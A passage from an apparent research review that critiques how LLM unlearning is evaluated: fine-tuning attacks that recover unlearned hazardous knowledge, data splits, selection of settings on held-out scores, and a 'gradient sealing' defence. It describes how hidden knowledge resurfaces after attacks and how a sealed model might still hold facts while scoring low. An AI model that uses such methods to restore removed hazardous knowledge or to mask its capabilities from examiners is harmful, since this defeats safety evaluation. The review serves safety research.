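The ratio of the two drops is 13.0/2.0, or 6.5. Across three models and five datasets, these ratios ranged from 4 to 40, with a median of 10. They compare how far each method lowered the score, so a ratio of 40 does not mean that a model treated with RepSelect is 40 times less likely to answer correctly. A ratio can also be large mainly because the older method did almost nothing. If the older method lowers the score by 0.3 points and the new one by 12, the ratio is 40. If the older method had lowered it by 0.6 points, the ratio would be only 20, although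 little would have changed for anyone using the model. The same caution applies to the claim that CIR reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best earlier method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

In the biology example, most of the difference existed before the attack. RepSelect had lowered the score by 14.0 points, about six times NPO's 2.3, and the fine-tuning attack undid only a small part of either drop. RepSelect did better there mainly because it could unlearn much more before reaching the shared limit on damage to ordinary text. In the tests on tendencies, RepSelect resisted the attack itself better than older methods. On a set of harmful replies about animals, the older methods matched RepSelect before the attack but lost their whole effect after it.

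A small change per token can add up over a long answer. Sondej and colleagues note that if the score falls by 13%, a 50-token answer keeps only 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. That figure applies to one exact wording, and a model might still express the fact differently or recognise it among four options. They therefore also had the models write answers freely and measured the share of the reference answer's words that appeared. After the attack, this share was 28.3% for the original model, 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect. Some of the remaining matches must be common words or words from the question, but their number is unknown without a never-taught control.

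Such a control would also show whether the unlearning went too far. RepSelect makes the statements in the forget set less probable. If a model never trained on a fact would give the correct answer a score of 6%, a score of 2% after unlearning is a trace of the fact. An examiner can check for this by ranking all four options by score and counting how often the correct one comes last.

A test with worked examples in the prompt raises the same concern. Sondej and colleagues put five biology questions with their answers before each test question. The NPO-treated model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.511, almost the same as the original model's 0.517. Five answers to other questions could hardly have taught it so much, so NPO had clearly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The RepSelect-treated model stayed at 0.001. The results table labels these scores as accuracy, but a model without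 the knowledge would score about 0.25 by guessing on four-option questions. If the label is right, the RepSelect model either avoids the correct option or no longer responds with any of the options, which a lack of knowledge alone would not explain.

### Choosing settings by the held-out score

Sondej and colleagues used a program to try 30 combinations of settings for each method. The program unlearned and attacked a model with each combination, searching for the lowest answer probability on the held-out questions after the attack. They then reported the average of the 10 best trials on those questions. Using the same questions to choose the settings and to judge them makes every method look better than it would on new questions.

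Selection alone cannot explain a gap as large as the one in biology. If 30 trials differed only by chance, the best 10 would average about one standard deviation better than all 30. RepSelect and NPO differed by 11 points after the attack, so the random variation between trials would have to be very large to produce that gap. Selection could easily determine the ranking of methods that are only a point or two apart.

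Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they selected trials using the same score they report, which could favour methods whose results vary more from trial to trial. They therefore also compared the median trial of each search. In most of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the older methods achieved almost no unlearning in their median trial, while RepSelect kept most of its advantage. This is good evidence that the result was not produced by a few lucky trials.

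Using the median trial does not make V independent of the search, because the program used earlier scores on V to choose later settings. The median also depends on the range of settings searched. Suppose a method works well only in a narrow part of its range, and 20 of its 30 trials use a learning rate too low to change much. Its median trial will show almost no unlearning, although a developer who tuned it properly would get a good result. The analysis is therefore strong evidence that RepSelect is easy to tune, but weaker evidence about how the methods compare at their best.

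The other two groups made similar choices on a smaller scale. Sondej and Yang tried five unlearning rates for each method and selected a run by its accuracy after the attack. The questions they had set aside protected the general design of CIR from this problem, but apparently not the final choice of rate. Xiao and colleagues chose the number of directions that MCU removes partly by accuracy after RTT. Their published comparison suggests that this did little to make the result look better. In biology they report 26.4% with 8 directions, although 4, 16 and 32 gave slightly lower scores. With 2 directions, accuracy after the attack was 36.7%, worse than without MCU.

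The examiner can fix this the same way as when choosing a checkpoint, by selecting on one held-out set and reporting on another. With 189 biology questions, the examiner could give 94 to the attacker, use 47 to choose settings and keep 48 for the final score. This leaves fewer questions for the final score, which matters when the whole collection has fewer than 200.

### Facts, people and documents on both sides

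The WMDP splits in all three studies divide the data by question, not by source. They are based on WMDP-Deduped, which lacks source records, so the number of remaining siblings is unknown. How often those siblings end up on opposite sides depends on the size of the attacker's share. In the CIR and MCU tests, as in Deeb and Roger's, a held-out question's sibling has about an 80% chance of being in T. With Sondej and colleagues' equal halves, the chance is 50%. Equal halves therefore reduce leakage and give a larger test set, but they leave the attacker fewer facts to use in uncovering hidden knowledge.

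Leakage makes unlearning methods look less effective than they are, so the low scores of the best methods are impressive despite it. It also makes small differences between methods harder to interpret.

Sondej and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, where the split is weaker still. They unlearned 801 passages about ten people and gave the attacker a random 400 of them. The test was 164 fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same ten people. A passage about a person's career may well contain the answer to a test sentence. This design measures how well a model resists an attacker who has half the material and wants the rest, but it can't establish whether a recovered answer was in the weights before the attack. To check that, the examiner would have to unlearn the passages about all ten people, give the attacker those about eight and test only on the other two.

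Two of their five datasets concern tendencies, such as flattering the user. As with arithmetic, splitting these datasets by source cannot produce independent held-out examples, because every example displays the same behaviour. A model that learns to flatter from 250 conversations should also flatter in the next one, whether or not it flattered users before that training.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method to stop a model from learning forbidden material after release, even if it never knew that material. The method uses a common component of neural networks that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the input is −3, a small weight change might raise it to −2.9, but the output is still zero, so training receives no signal that the change helped. Many language models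 use smoother versions of this component, in which the signal is very weak instead of absent. The method fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on examples of the forbidden material to find the components that respond most. Then, in the original model, it pushes those components' inputs far below zero on such material, while training the model to keep its other abilities.

If this works, RTT becomes much harder to interpret, because a sealed model could contain every fact in V and still score badly after the attack. Checking accuracy on T would reveal this, just as it reveals failed training runs.

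Li, Wang and colleagues first tested older methods on TOFU. They started from a model that had never trained on 20 of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, they gave the defender 4 facts and the attacker 8, and held out another 8. The scores reported for this experiment measure how readily the model reproduces the attacker's 8 facts. After fine-tuning, the score rose from 0.112 to 0.326 for a model treated with NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 for one treated with RMU. Since the original model had never trained on these facts, both rises came entirely from new learning rather than recovery.

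Scoring the attacker's own facts is reasonable when the question is whether someone can teach the model. The split's limitation is that the defender has already seen 4 facts about every author in the attack, although no single fact appears on both sides. The experiment can therefore show whether a defence extends to further facts about people the defender had anticipated. To test whether it extends to other people, the researchers would have to give the defender all the facts about 10 authors and the attacker all the facts about the other 10.

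WMDP allows a similar division by document, with some of the forget-set papers going to the developer and the rest to the attacker. This separates the two sets of training texts from each other but not from the test questions. If the examiner still asks every official question, some answers will be in the attacker's papers and others only in the developer's. A high score could then mean that the attacker taught the model the facts or that unlearning failed to remove them. The examiner could distinguish these explanations by scoring the questions from each set of papers separately, but that requires the unpublished record of which paper each question came from.

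How much related material a split keeps out of T depends on what the examiner matches. Suppose a question in V asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, and its source is a biography. The table compares three rules for deciding what to exclude from T.

| Material that could be in T | Match exact strings | Match document identifiers | Keep everything about a person together |
|---|---|---|---|
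| The biography's sentence about the accession, copied into another document | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Another sentence in the biography that gives the year in different words | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A paraphrase in a history of Spain | Missed | Missed | Caught if someone links it to the king |
| A coin catalogue that dates his first portrait to 1975 | Missed | Missed | Caught if someone links it to the king |
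| A question about Franco's death, two days before the accession | Missed | Missed | Missed if it is grouped under Franco |

A program can easily match exact strings and document identifiers, but grouping by person depends on good labels. Grouping by person also works for models that take images, since it keeps a portrait and a biography of the same person together even though they share no text.

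The table below applies these distinctions to the tests of Deeb and Roger and to the newer studies.

| Study and data | Unit of the split | Could T and V share a source? | Never-taught control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger, WMDP-Deduped | Question, after deletion of near-duplicates | Yes | None reported |
| Deeb and Roger, MMLU | Broad subject category | Unlikely | None reported |
| Deeb and Roger, invented birthdays | Person | No, once they had replaced the duplicate names | Yes |
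| Sondej and Yang, WMDP | Question | Yes | None reported |
| Xiao and colleagues, WMDP | Question | Yes | None reported |
| Xiao and colleagues, Years | Event | Only if events are connected | None reported |
| Sondej and colleagues, WMDP | Question | Yes | None reported |
| Sondej and colleagues, RWKU | Passages for the attack, separate sentences for the test | Yes, the same ten people | None reported |
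| Li, Wang and colleagues, first TOFU experiment | Fact within each author | Yes, the same 20 authors | The starting model had never learned the facts |
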